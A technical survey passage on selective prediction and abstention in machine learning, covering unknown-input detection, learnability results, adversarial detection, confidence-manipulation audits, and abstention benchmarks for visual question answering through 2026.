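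Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well existing methods detect both misclassified inputs and inputs from unknown classes. In their example, a classifier for lions and tigers should be confident when it labels either animal correctly, and have low confidence for a mislabelled lion, a leopard or a car. In one of their two benchmarks, 40 classes of CIFAR-100 are known, the other 60 serve as similar unknowns, and house numbers, textures, scenes and random noise serve as distant ones. Methods that need examples of unknown inputs get them from a separate dataset, so nobody can tune a method on the test unknowns.

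Methods designed to catch ordinary errors did poorly on unknown inputs, and some popular methods for unknown inputs made ordinary errors harder to detect. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, did best overall but could still be improved on unknown inputs.

Jaeger and colleagues covered more sources of error. In their illustration, a classifier for apes and bears may also be given a blurred ape, a breed of ape missing from its training data, a meerkat or a house number. Only the first two belong to a known class. The table gives some of their results for a vision transformer with CIFAR-100 as the known data. Values are the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) times 1,000, and lower is better. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, taking the spread of the features into account.

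| Test images | Maximum softmax | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Unfamiliar subclasses of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

The plain softmax, in some cases averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best wherever the right answer was a known class. The distance improved on it by 8% for the new classes from CIFAR-10, but was about 50% worse on ordinary images. The distance isn't reliable for new classes either, since its AURC was 360, compared with 267 for the softmax, on wildlife photographs with some animal classes held out of training.

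Jaeger and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons had probably put the softmax at a disadvantage. Computers usually store its output as a 32-bit number, and when a network is very confident, many of its probabilities round to exactly 1, so those inputs can no longer be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right labels from wrong ones was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit.

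These results fit the combined rule. The softmax is a good guide to m, the other scores give weak evidence about u, and a threshold on any single score leaves out either m or u. But Jaeger and colleagues didn't test weighted sums, so their study doesn't show how much a weighted sum would improve on a single score.

### Estimating u without labelled unknowns

Nobody has a labelled sample of the unknown inputs that a system will meet, but a working system can record everything it receives. The recordings are a mixture of known and unknown inputs without labels. Franc and colleagues and Narasimhan and colleagues both use such a mixture, and the idea takes four steps:

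1. Put equal numbers of training inputs and recorded inputs together.
2. Train a second classifier to tell which of the two sets an input came from. Its odds for "recorded" estimate q(x), how common inputs like x are in the recordings relative to the training set.
3. Estimate π, the share of unknown inputs in the recordings.
4. Compute u(x) = 1 − (1 − π)/q(x).

If 20% of the recorded inputs are unknown, an ordinary 7 is 0.8 times as common in the recordings as in the training set, so q = 0.8 and u = 0. An input that is twice as common in the recordings has q = 2 and u = 0.6.

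Inputs that are certainly known reveal π, because for them q equals 1 − π, so the third step is not circular. Narasimhan and colleagues average q over a small set of such inputs. Franc and colleagues build the same fact into the second classifier. In the example, a perfect classifier never assigns more than a 1/1.8, or 56%, probability that an input came from the training set, because known inputs also appear in the recordings. An ordinary logistic classifier can go up to 100%, so Franc and colleagues add a term to its formula that limits the probability, and they learn the limit from the data.

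The estimate assumes that known inputs look the same in the recordings as in training. If dust settles on a bank's scanner, images of ordinary digits with dust marks will be more common in the recordings than in the training set, and the method will treat them as unknown. The estimate of u is also specific to the share of unknown inputs in the recordings. If that share later falls from 20% to 2%, u for the input with q = 2 falls from 60% to 11%. The score in Franc and colleagues' version doesn't depend on this share, because it uses the density ratio.

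### How well the sum works

Franc and colleagues tested their method with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They plotted their combined risk, with α = 0.5, against the share of known images accepted. The table gives the area under this curve, where lower is better. The unknown images come from NINCO and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

| Score | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
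| Maximum softmax alone | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| Estimated density ratio alone | 16.7 | 12.7 |
| SIRC with the best published novelty score | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Sum with the best published novelty score | 13.4 | 6.8 |
| SIRC with the estimated density ratio | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Sum with the estimated density ratio | 7.4 | 4.2 |

A sum helped little on NINCO until it used a good estimate of the density ratio. That estimate was no use on its own because it does not identify ordinary errors.

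Much of SIRC's disadvantage in the last two rows of the table seems to come from how it sets its constants. Franc and colleagues also learned the ratio from unmixed samples of unknown images and tuned both methods on the test data, and the two were then about equal on NINCO, at 6.6 for SIRC and 6.7 for the sum. The sum's practical advantage is that the formula supplies its weight, so it needs no tuning.

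These tests also favoured the estimated ratio, because half of the recorded images were unknown and came from the same collection as the unknown images in the test. Narasimhan and colleagues varied the source of the recorded unknowns, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. Learning the ratio from recordings gave the best result on five of seven collections when the recorded unknowns came from the test collection. When they came from elsewhere, a sum that used only known data and a published novelty score did better in seven of ten comparisons.

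Relying on a published score is risky because it can do better than the softmax on some unknown inputs and worse on others. One of these sums used a score based on the part of an image's features that the main directions of the training data don't explain. Compared with the softmax, it reduced the area under the risk curve from 0.318 to 0.204 when the unknowns were house numbers, but raised it from 0.350 to 0.461 when they were textures. An engineer who doesn't know what the unknown inputs will be can't tell in advance whether the score will help.

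### What known data alone can't teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general when the learner sees only known data. A problem is learnable in their sense if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as one likes to the best available detector, however the known and unknown inputs are distributed. Franc and colleagues extended the result to systems that must also avoid errors on known inputs, and showed that it holds whenever the learner has at least two different selection rules to choose from.

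Suppose, for example, that known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that the system may reject at most 10% of them. In one case, all unknown inputs fall between 0 and 1, and in another they all fall between 9 and 10. In either case, rejecting that tenth of the range would catch every unknown input. But the training data are the same in both cases, so the learner picks the same rejector. That rejector can cover only a tenth of the range, so in at least one case it accepts at least half of the unknown inputs, however much training data the learner has.

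Recorded inputs help because they cluster between 0 and 1 in the first world and between 9 and 10 in the second. The four-step method uses this information.

The example depends on known and unknown inputs sharing the same region. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also covers the case where they never overlap. With one known class and a finite number of possible inputs, learning succeeds only if the learner can choose any pattern of acceptances and rejections, except possibly rejecting every input. Such a learner can accept the inputs it has seen and reject the rest, and with enough examples it will have seen nearly all the known inputs it is likely to encounter. The number of possible photographs is also finite, but far too large for this method to be useful.

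Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the existing theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They separate uniform learnability, where one number of examples must be enough for every distribution, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may vary. Several negative results become positive under the weaker requirement. The two worlds above remain unlearnable because no number of examples can distinguish them.

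### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The unknown inputs discussed so far occurred naturally. An adversary can instead choose inputs after studying the system, for example by making small changes to a photograph until the classifier mislabels it. Rejecting such images seems easier than labelling them correctly, since the system only has to detect that something is wrong.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that in one sense it is hardly easier. Suppose a system with a detector is robust up to distance ε. It labels a normal image x correctly, and for any altered version within ε of x it either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2:

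1. Take the image to be classified, z, which may be an altered version of x.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label that the system gives to that image.

If z is within ε/2 of x, the search will find at least one image, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of z, and therefore within ε of x. The detector accepted that image, so its label must be right.

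The search would take far too long to run, so the proof is useful for checking claims about detectors rather than for building classifiers. If a detector catches every change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, then a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4 levels must exist in principle. Tramèr applied this test to 13 published detectors. For 11 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers had built, which suggests that the detectors had been tested against weak attacks.

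The reduction also works in the other direction. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, a system can reject any image within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an adversary moves an image x by up to ε and gets a wrong label. The image halfway between x and the altered image is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. It is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so the system rejects the altered image. With unlimited computing time, a reject option therefore at most doubles the distance that a system can withstand.

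In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) put no limit on how far the adversary may move an input. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, any of which the adversary may have chosen with full knowledge of the system. It trains a classifier and looks for a second one that agrees with it on the training data but disagrees on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs where the two disagree, then repeats the search on the rest. In the earlier example, where any cut-off between 4 and 6 fits the training data, an adversary might submit a thousand copies of 5. Two classifiers that fit the training data can disagree on every copy, so the algorithm rejects all thousand.

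The algorithm is guaranteed, with high probability, to answer few test inputs wrongly and to reject few ordinary inputs. With n training examples and n test inputs, both rates shrink roughly in proportion to √(v/n), where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the family of classifiers can produce. Under this guarantee, the algorithm may still reject all of the adversary's inputs.

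The main form of the guarantee assumes that some classifier in the family labels every input correctly, including those the adversary chose. It therefore doesn't cover a letter shown to a digit reader, because the letter has no correct label. The algorithm also needs all the test inputs before it answers any, and a way to find the best-fitting classifier in the family. Modern neural networks can fit almost any labelling of their training data, so their v is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. El-Yaniv and Wiener's system, which answers only where all candidate classifiers agree, has the same weakness with flexible families.

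### When the owner wants the system to decline

A system's owner can also use a reject option to hide discrimination. A lender that turns down a group of applicants may attract a regulator's attention. If its model labels them "uncertain" instead, they go to a slow manual review, and many may give up. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an owner can train a model to have low confidence for chosen people while still ranking the right label first. The model's accuracy hardly changes, so an audit of accuracy doesn't expose the manipulation.

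On a credit dataset, they lowered the model's confidence for a group that made up 2.2% of the data. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before and 91.8% after. Calibration worsened, because the model was now right about these people far more often than its confidence implied. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and reached about 11 points in the affected confidence band.

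An auditor can look for such gaps, but the lender may refuse to hand over its model or may report invented confidence scores. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The lender commits to a model, which it can't later swap for another, and the auditor supplies labelled reference cases. The lender then proves that each confidence score came from that model and that no confidence band has a gap above an agreed limit, while the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

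For the credit model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case. Rabanser and colleagues estimated that a ResNet-50 that predicts age from photographs of faces would need 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per face, so a check with 1,000 faces would take nearly four days on the laptop they used. The reference cases must also include enough of the people whom the owner targeted, and detection got worse as the researchers removed them. A failed check gives the auditor a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, since an honest owner's model can also be badly calibrated.

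The check covers only the model's confidence in its labels, which is m in the combined rule. An owner whose system also rejects unfamiliar inputs could claim that an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data. Testing that claim would require a similar check on u.

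## Abstention reaches visual question answering, 2018 to 2024

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a written question about it, such as "What color is the bus?", and returns an answer. The systems of the late 2010s treated this as classification, using the few thousand most common answers in the training data, such as "yes", "2" and "red", as the classes. A softmax gave each answer a probability. A threshold on the largest probability, which researchers in question answering call MaxProb, gives such a system a reject option without further training.

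The older framework doesn't fit this task perfectly, because an answer about a photograph can be partly right in a way that labeling a digit as a 7 can't. Several people looking at the same photograph may call the weather "sunny", "clear" or "nice". A model may also split probability among similar answers. If it gives "sunny" 45% and "clear" 40%, its MaxProb is 45%, which is lower than for a question where it gives "yes" 60% and "no" 40%, although the weather answer is much more likely to be acceptable.

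Novelty is also harder to locate, because it can lie in the combination of an ordinary image and an ordinary question. Photographs of bears are common, and so are questions about helmets, but "Is the bear wearing a helmet?" is an unusual question for most photographs of bears. A rejector that checks the image and the question separately would miss this.

Much stronger models have since replaced the models researchers tested between 2018 and 2024, so the scores are outdated. Comparisons between ways of abstaining on the same model are more likely to remain valid.

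### Questions from blind photographers

Most early VQA datasets paired good photographs with questions that paid workers had made up. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) instead used questions from blind people who wanted to know the answers. Each person took a picture with a phone and recorded a spoken question, most often "What is this?". After removing material that could identify someone, the researchers had 31,173 questions.

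A blind photographer can't check whether a picture is in focus or shows the relevant side of a box. The ten crowd workers who answered each question could therefore reply "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it didn't show what the question was about. At least half the workers gave one of these replies for 28.63% of the questions, including one that asked for an expiration date.

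Models trained on VQA v2, the standard dataset of the time, were only about 14% accurate on VizWiz questions. Their lists of possible answers included few of the common answers in VizWiz. Training on VizWiz raised the best model's accuracy to 47.5%, compared with 75% for people. More than half of its correct answers were "unanswerable". The model was right on 77.6% of unanswerable questions, but on only 29.4% of the large group whose answers were neither numbers nor yes or no.

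"Unanswerable" works here like the background class in open-set recognition, and the choice of training examples mattered again. Gurari and colleagues tested an existing detector of irrelevant questions, trained on questions that researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong images. Its average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 30.6% on VizWiz. A random ranking would score roughly 29%, the share of unanswerable questions. A detector trained on VizWiz reached 71.7%. With only the image, it still reached 64%, probably because many of the pictures were blurred, dark or badly framed.

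### Text questions from unfamiliar sources

A model can also get a question wrong when the answer is clear. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied this problem with text alone. Their model answered questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, which included trivia and news questions.

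They argue that rejecting everything unfamiliar would be too cautious, because such models answer many unfamiliar questions correctly. In open-set recognition, by contrast, a digit classifier can never label a letter correctly. It is therefore more useful to predict whether an answer is wrong, using unfamiliarity only as a clue.

MaxProb gave good confidence estimates on SQuAD but was too high on the other datasets, so a single threshold accepted too many wrong answers on them. Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. It used only the passage length, the answer length and the five largest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 questions from SQuAD and 1,600 from an outside dataset, which was never the outside dataset used in the test.

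The table gives the average coverage over all 20 pairings of outside datasets.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 20% risk | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, answering model also trained on outside questions | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and outside questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
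| Perfect selection | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Outside questions were more useful for training the calibrator than for training the model that answers. Dropout, which used no outside questions, did slightly better than this calibrator, but it needs 30 runs of the model for each question and access to the model's internals.

Every question in these datasets had an answer in its passage. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) note in *Reliable Visual Question Answering* that the method did not extend to unanswerable questions from the same domain. This is unsurprising, since the calibrator's few inputs don't directly indicate whether the passage holds an answer. The limitation is serious for VQA, where unanswerable questions are common.

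### Partial credit

Whitehead and colleagues brought selective classification to VQA. They used VQA v2, which has ten human answers for every question, and first had to decide what counts as an error. The usual measure gives an answer

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1),

averaged over the ten ways of leaving one person out. An answer that matches one of the ten people gets 0.3, two matches give 0.6, three give 0.9, and four or more give full credit. Selective risk is then the average of 1 − accuracy over the questions that the system answers. If it answers ten questions, eight with full credit, one with 0.9 and one with 0.3, the risk is (0.1 + 0.7)/10, or 8%.

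Partial credit lowers the best coverage any rejector can reach. If every answer were either right or wrong, a model with 70.0% accuracy could answer 70.7% of questions at 1% risk with perfect selection. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate model in the study, had 70.0% accuracy, but some of that came from partly right answers, so perfect selection would have let it answer only 65.7% of questions at the same risk.

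The official test answers weren't public, so Whitehead and colleagues built their own test set from the validation data. They trained the VQA models on about 444,000 training questions and split the 214,000 validation questions into three parts that shared no images: 40% for training the rejectors and checking the VQA models, 10% for checking the rejectors and choosing thresholds, and 50% for the final test.

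### Three confidence scores

They compared three scores on each of four VQA models:

- **MaxProb** takes the model's own probabilities as they are.
- **Calibration** multiplies each answer's logit by its own learned weight and adds a learned constant, then takes the largest softmax probability. This method is called vector scaling.
- **Selector** is a small separate network that predicts the accuracy of the answer. Its inputs are the VQA model's internal representations of the image, the question and the two combined, along with the logits for all the answers.

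The Selector applies the same idea as the calibrator for text but uses far more information. It is trained to estimate a fixed model's expected error at each input, which Franc and colleagues proved is the ideal score for that model.

The table gives the results for CLIP-ViL, averaged over ten training runs.

| Score | Coverage at 1% risk | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.8% | 34.1% | 54.0% | 82.3% |
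| Calibration | 12.4% | 36.0% | 54.0% | 82.5% |
| Selector | 15.7% | 37.9% | 55.8% | 82.7% |
| Perfect selection | 65.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% | 87.5% |

The choice of score hardly affects coverage at 20% risk, but at 1% risk the Selector more than doubles it, though coverage is still 50 points below that of perfect selection. The area under the risk-coverage curve shows little of this difference, since it improves only from 10.8% to 10.2%.

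More accurate models did not always answer more questions at low risk. With MaxProb, CLIP-ViL was 2.5 points more accurate than ViLBERT, but its coverage at 1% risk was lower than ViLBERT's 7.5%. This small difference may be chance, since ViLBERT had only one run. In a more informative experiment, the researchers used the Selector's training questions to train CLIP-ViL instead. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 70.5%, but coverage at 1% risk with MaxProb was 6.6%, compared with 12.9% when the same questions were used to train a Selector. At 20% risk, the questions were slightly more useful for training CLIP-ViL than for training a Selector.

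Whitehead and colleagues wrote that they left out temperature scaling because it can't change the ranking of inputs. That is true with two classes, but not with the thousands of answers in VQA. Temperature scaling is a special case of vector scaling in which every answer has the same weight and no constants are added, so some of the gain from calibration may come from temperature alone.

They attribute part of the Selector's advantage to synonyms. The VQA models were trained with a separate yes-or-no loss for each answer, so "sunny" and "clear" could both get high logits. MaxProb then applies a softmax, which splits the probability between them. A Selector can learn from the logits that a tie between synonyms is harmless. A threshold on the largest logit would also avoid the split, but it wasn't among the three scores.

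### What the Selector needs to know

An ablation, which removes parts of a system to find out which ones matter, gave these coverages at 1% risk:

| What the Selector receives | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.00% |
| Question only | 0.02% |
| Answer logits only | 5.1% |
| Image representation that depends on the question | 11.4% |
| Combined representation of image and question | 13.3% |
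| All four inputs | 12.9% |

The results suggest that difficulty often lies in the pairing of image and question. A Selector given only the question did fairly well at looser targets, reaching 76% coverage at 20% risk, because some kinds of question are easier than others. But it could not identify a group of questions that were almost always safe to answer. Some of this failure is due to the Selector having no information about the model's answer. However, the question-dependent image representation does not directly contain the answer either, and a Selector using it reached 11.4% coverage at the strict target.

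The training target mattered as much as the inputs. With all four inputs, a Selector trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones reached 6.5% coverage, half that of one trained to predict graded accuracy.

The Selector also answered a different mix of questions from MaxProb. At thresholds suited to a very high penalty for errors, it answered 1.1 times as many of the questions that need no image, and 2.4 times as many of the hardest questions that need both the image and the text. MaxProb therefore achieved a low error rate partly by answering questions for which the image hardly mattered.

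### A charge for wrong answers

The coverages above use the best threshold for the test data. When Whitehead and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data for another model, VisualBERT, the Selector's risk at the 1% target was about 0.2 points too high. That is close, but two systems with different actual risks are hard to compare by coverage. They therefore proposed a single score, Effective Reliability, for a chosen penalty c:

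- an answer that matches at least one person earns its accuracy,
- an answer that matches nobody earns −c,
- an abstention earns 0.

The system's score is the average over all questions. The penalty determines how confident the system should be before it answers, much as the costs do in Chow's rule. If the system abstains on exactly the questions it would get wrong, its score equals its ordinary accuracy.

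| CLIP-ViL with | c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 47.7 | −153.3 | −2,162.8 |
| MaxProb | 54.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 |
| Calibration | 55.0 | 23.2 | 5.3 |
| Selector | 55.5 | 25.9 | 8.0 |
| Perfect abstention | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The values are percentages. About 22.3% of CLIP-ViL's answers matched no annotator's answer, so without abstention its score at c = 100 is roughly 70 − 100 × 22.3, or −2,160. The Selector's score of 8.0 is modest, since a system that never answers scores 0. At c = 100, the Selector answered 11.4% of the questions, with a risk of 0.6%.

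At a penalty of c = 100, Effective Reliability scores an answer 0.3 if one person in ten gave it and −100 if nobody did, even if it is a good synonym for an answer people gave. The researchers checked every penalised answer at this setting by hand and found that about 93% were wrong. For CLIP-ViL with the Selector, the share was 87%. Counting its other penalised answers as abstentions raised its score in one run from 8.7 to 9.3 and did not change the ranking of the three methods.

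### Learning from other models' mistakes

Training a Selector requires examples of the VQA model's errors, but the model makes too few errors on the questions it was trained on. One version of CLIP-ViL answered 87% of its training questions correctly but only 71% of the test questions. Setting questions aside for the Selector solves this problem but leaves fewer for training the VQA model.

Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, found a way to use every question for both:

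1. Divide the training questions into ten subsets that share no images.
2. Train ten VQA models, each on nine of the subsets.
3. Let each model answer the questions in the subset it has not seen, and record the accuracy of every answer.
4. Train the final VQA model on all the questions.
5. Train its Selector on all the questions, with the recorded accuracies as targets.

The Selector learns which questions are hard for models of this kind, even if the final model has memorised the answers. The ten extra models are needed only for training, and for one VQA model, using two extra models worked almost as well as using ten.

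For CLIP-ViL, coverage at 1% risk was 6.5% when the Selector learned from the model's answers to its training questions, 15.8% when it learned from answers to held-out questions, and 18.4% with the new method. The best result, 32.9%, came from OFA-Large, a larger and more accurate model. Dancette and colleagues describe this as double the previous best of 15.8%, but most of the gain came from the change of model. A Selector trained the old way on OFA-Large reached 30.9%, so the new training added 2 points.

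They also tried training the VQA model and the Selector together, as SelectiveNet does. With the smaller OFA-Base, joint training gave 16.0% coverage at 1% risk, compared with 26.6% when they trained the Selector after the VQA model. Answer accuracy was nearly the same. They suggest that a Selector is hard to train while the model whose errors it predicts keeps changing.

### Mixtures with unfamiliar questions

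Dancette and colleagues then mixed VQA v2 with AdVQA, a dataset of questions people wrote to make VQA models fail. The photographs come from the same collection as those in VQA v2, so only the questions are unusual. The table gives OFA-Large's coverage at 1% risk, with the best threshold for each mixture.

| Share of AdVQA | MaxProb | Selector, questions set aside | Selector, learning from peers |
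|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3% | 30.9% | 32.9% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 23.5% | 25.4% |
| 33% | 0.1% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| 67% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.1% |

MaxProb became almost useless at this target when only one question in ten was unfamiliar. The Selectors did much better with that mix, but learning from peers lost its advantage once half the questions were unfamiliar.

When thresholds were chosen in advance on VQA v2 alone, OFA-Large's Effective Reliability at c = 100 fell from 18.8 on ordinary questions to 10.3 when 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, and to −12.9 when 33% did. It would have scored zero by never answering. CLIP-ViL, a less accurate model trained in the same way, still scored 3.4 at 33%. As in image classification, a threshold chosen on familiar data failed when unfamiliar data was mixed in.

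Two remedies from earlier research didn't help. Adding measures of distance from the training data, as in novelty rejection, gave coverage of 19.0% to 19.9% at 1% risk on the mixture with 10% AdVQA, compared with 19.1% without them. Training the Selector on outside questions, as Kamath and colleagues had done with text, lowered coverage from 19.0% to 18.5%.

At 1% risk, OFA-Base with an ordinary Selector answered 9.3% of questions when half the test came from VizWiz, whose photographs were unfamiliar, compared with 3.2% when half came from AdVQA. MaxProb answered almost no questions in either case. Dancette and colleagues suggest that VizWiz is easier to tell apart from VQA v2 because both its pictures and its questions look different.

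### Gathering evidence before abstaining

By 2023, many vision-language models wrote their answers in words instead of choosing from a list, but they still abstained too often under strict limits on risk. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, tested one of them, BLIP2, on A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that require common sense and outside knowledge. With the threshold set for at most 10% risk, BLIP2 answered under 4% of the questions and abstained on 94% of those it would have answered correctly.

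In one of their examples, BLIP2 says with low confidence that a floor has tiles of two colors. Asked which colors they are, it confidently answers red and white, which implies that there are two. Their algorithm, ReCoVERR, looks for such support before it abstains:

1. If the model's confidence is above the threshold, give the answer.
2. Otherwise, turn the question and answer into a statement, such as "The floor has two tile colors", and collect general descriptions of the image from other vision models.
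3. Have a language model write ten further questions about the image, and let the vision-language model answer them.
4. Keep only the answers that are reliable and relevant. With a risk limit of 10%, a reliable answer has a confidence of at least 90%. A relevant one noticeably changes the probability of the statement when it is replaced by its opposite.
5. Give the original answer if the evidence makes the statement at least 90% probable. If not, repeat from step 3, and abstain after ten rounds.

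Evidence can also count against an answer. BLIP2's tentative answer was that the colors of a bus matched the U.K. flag, but it then described the bus as yellow and blue with high confidence, so ReCoVERR abstained.

The fourth step needs calibrated confidence, not just a good ranking. When Srinivasan and colleagues lowered the required confidence from 80% to 50% in a test with a 20% risk limit, the risk for BLIP2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%.

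The table gives coverage on A-OKVQA, with the actual risk in brackets. BLIP2 and InstructBLIP used recalibrated confidence scores.

| Model | Risk limit | Threshold alone | ReCoVERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 10% | 3.4% (4.1%) | 23.6% (14.0%) |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 26.4% (8.5%) | 38.7% (11.8%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 25.1% (8.2%) | 45.4% (11.3%) |
| BLIP2 | 20% | 21.9% (11.9%) | 36.7% (16.1%) |
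| InstructBLIP | 20% | 56.6% (17.5%) | 65.0% (18.6%) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20% | 59.3% (16.5%) | 72.7% (19.5%) |

ReCoVERR answered many more questions, but it exceeded the 10% error limit with every model. At the 20% limit, it went over only with BLIP2 without recalibration, reaching 21.7%. The answers it added were wrong more often than its answers overall. With LLaVA-1.5 at the 10% limit, about 15% of the added answers were wrong.

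Some of the gain in coverage therefore comes from accepting more risk. BLIP2 with the looser of the two plain thresholds answered 21.9% of the questions at 11.9% risk, nearly as many as ReCoVERR answered at 14.0% risk. For that model and risk limit, lowering the threshold would have achieved about as much as gathering evidence. ReCoVERR compares better with plain thresholds on LLaVA-1.5. Linear interpolation between that model's two plain-threshold results suggests a coverage of about 38% at 11.3% risk, where ReCoVERR reached 45.4%.

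The follow-up questions also helped LLaVA-1.5 more than BLIP2. At the 10% limit, the general descriptions from step 2 raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage to 30.0%, and the questions then raised it to 45.4%. BLIP2 reached 23.4% coverage with the descriptions alone, and up to a hundred follow-up questions per image added only 0.2 points.

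## Unanswerable questions and models that reply in free text, 2024 to 2026

ReCoVERR still compares a confidence score with a threshold before it gives an answer. Many vision-language models now run behind services that return only text, without the probabilities that produced it. Such a model abstains by writing something like "I cannot tell from this picture". Nobody sets a threshold for this, so a user can change how often the model abstains only by rewording the prompt.

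In selective classification, a system should decline the inputs it would get wrong. Many tests of free-text models instead reward a model for declining questions that can't be answered from the image. VizWiz got such questions from blind photographers, while most newer benchmarks create them on purpose. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) asked a small model which number was on a distant blue billboard in a photograph, and the model named one even though the billboard was too blurred to read.

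### Answerable questions that a model gets wrong

A question can have a clear answer in the image and still be too hard for the model. Suppose a sharp photograph shows 43 birds on a wire and the model counts 39. A good selective classifier would decline to answer, but a test of answerability would score that as a mistake.

Suppose a test has 50 unanswerable and 50 answerable questions, and the model would get 35 of the answerable ones right. The table compares two systems, each of which does its own job perfectly.

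| The system declines | Answers given | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Accuracy at detecting answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every unanswerable question | 50 | 15 | 30% | 100% |
| every question it would get wrong | 35 | 0 | 0% | 85% |

The second system never misleads its user but scores lower on answerability. Apart from lucky guesses, the two goals require the same response to unanswerable questions, so the difference comes entirely from answerable questions that are too hard for the model.

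### Making a question unanswerable

UNK-VQA (Guo and colleagues, 2024) alters image-question pairs from VQA v2 in five ways to make them unanswerable. Three change the image, by masking an object, copying or moving one, or making the context misleading. The other two change the question, by adding too many specifics or leaving out necessary details. TUBench, by Xingwei He and colleagues, has 2,354 questions about screenshots of code, geometry diagrams, tables and everyday photographs, and about half are unanswerable.

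MM-UPD, by Miyai and colleagues (2025), uses multiple-choice questions and has three kinds of unsolvable problem:

- **Absent answer:** the photograph shows a red bus, and the options for its colour are blue, green and yellow.
- **Incompatible answers:** the question asks for the colour of the bus, and the options are 3, 7 and 12.
- **Incompatible image:** the question asks about a bus, and the photograph shows a kitchen.

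As Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) note in *Dr. No*, MM-UPD pairs solvable and unsolvable versions of its questions. A paired score can give credit only when a model answers the solvable version correctly and declines the unsolvable one, so a model that always or never declines gets zero. If a model gets 80% of the solvable versions right and declines 50% of the unsolvable ones, its paired score lies between 30% and 50%, depending on how often it succeeds on both versions of the same question.

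### Clues that give the label away

Constructed questions can carry traces of their construction. He and Chen tested for this with probes, small classifiers trained on the internal representations of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One probe received only the question and its options, and another received only the image, so neither could compare the question with the image.

On MM-UPD, the text probe predicted answerability with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for always guessing "answerable". It reached 99.8% on absent answers, 98.1% on incompatible answers and 50.0% on incompatible images. The result on incompatible answers is less damaging than it looks, because the text alone shows that a question about colour is unanswerable when the only options are 3, 7 and 12. But in the absent-answer problems, whether the right option is missing should depend on the image. MM-UPD creates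 these problems by deleting an option, which leaves a trace in the list.

On TUBench's table questions, the image probe was 99.7% accurate because the makers had blanked out cells. On UNK-VQA, neither probe did noticeably better than guessing.

Such clues matter most for systems trained on similar examples. An off-the-shelf model has had no chance to learn that a short list of options means an unsolvable question, so the clues don't necessarily inflate its score. He and Chen also object that all three benchmarks either offer "unanswerable" as a choice or include a direct question about answerability. A model's score then measures how well it judges answerability when prompted, but not whether it would abstain without a reminder.

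### MM-AQA: damaged exam questions and documents

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) introduces MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions drawn from two existing ones. MMMU, a collection of university-level exam questions with images, supplies 553, and MMLongBench-Doc, a collection of questions about long documents, supplies 1,526. About 45% of the questions in each part are unanswerable.

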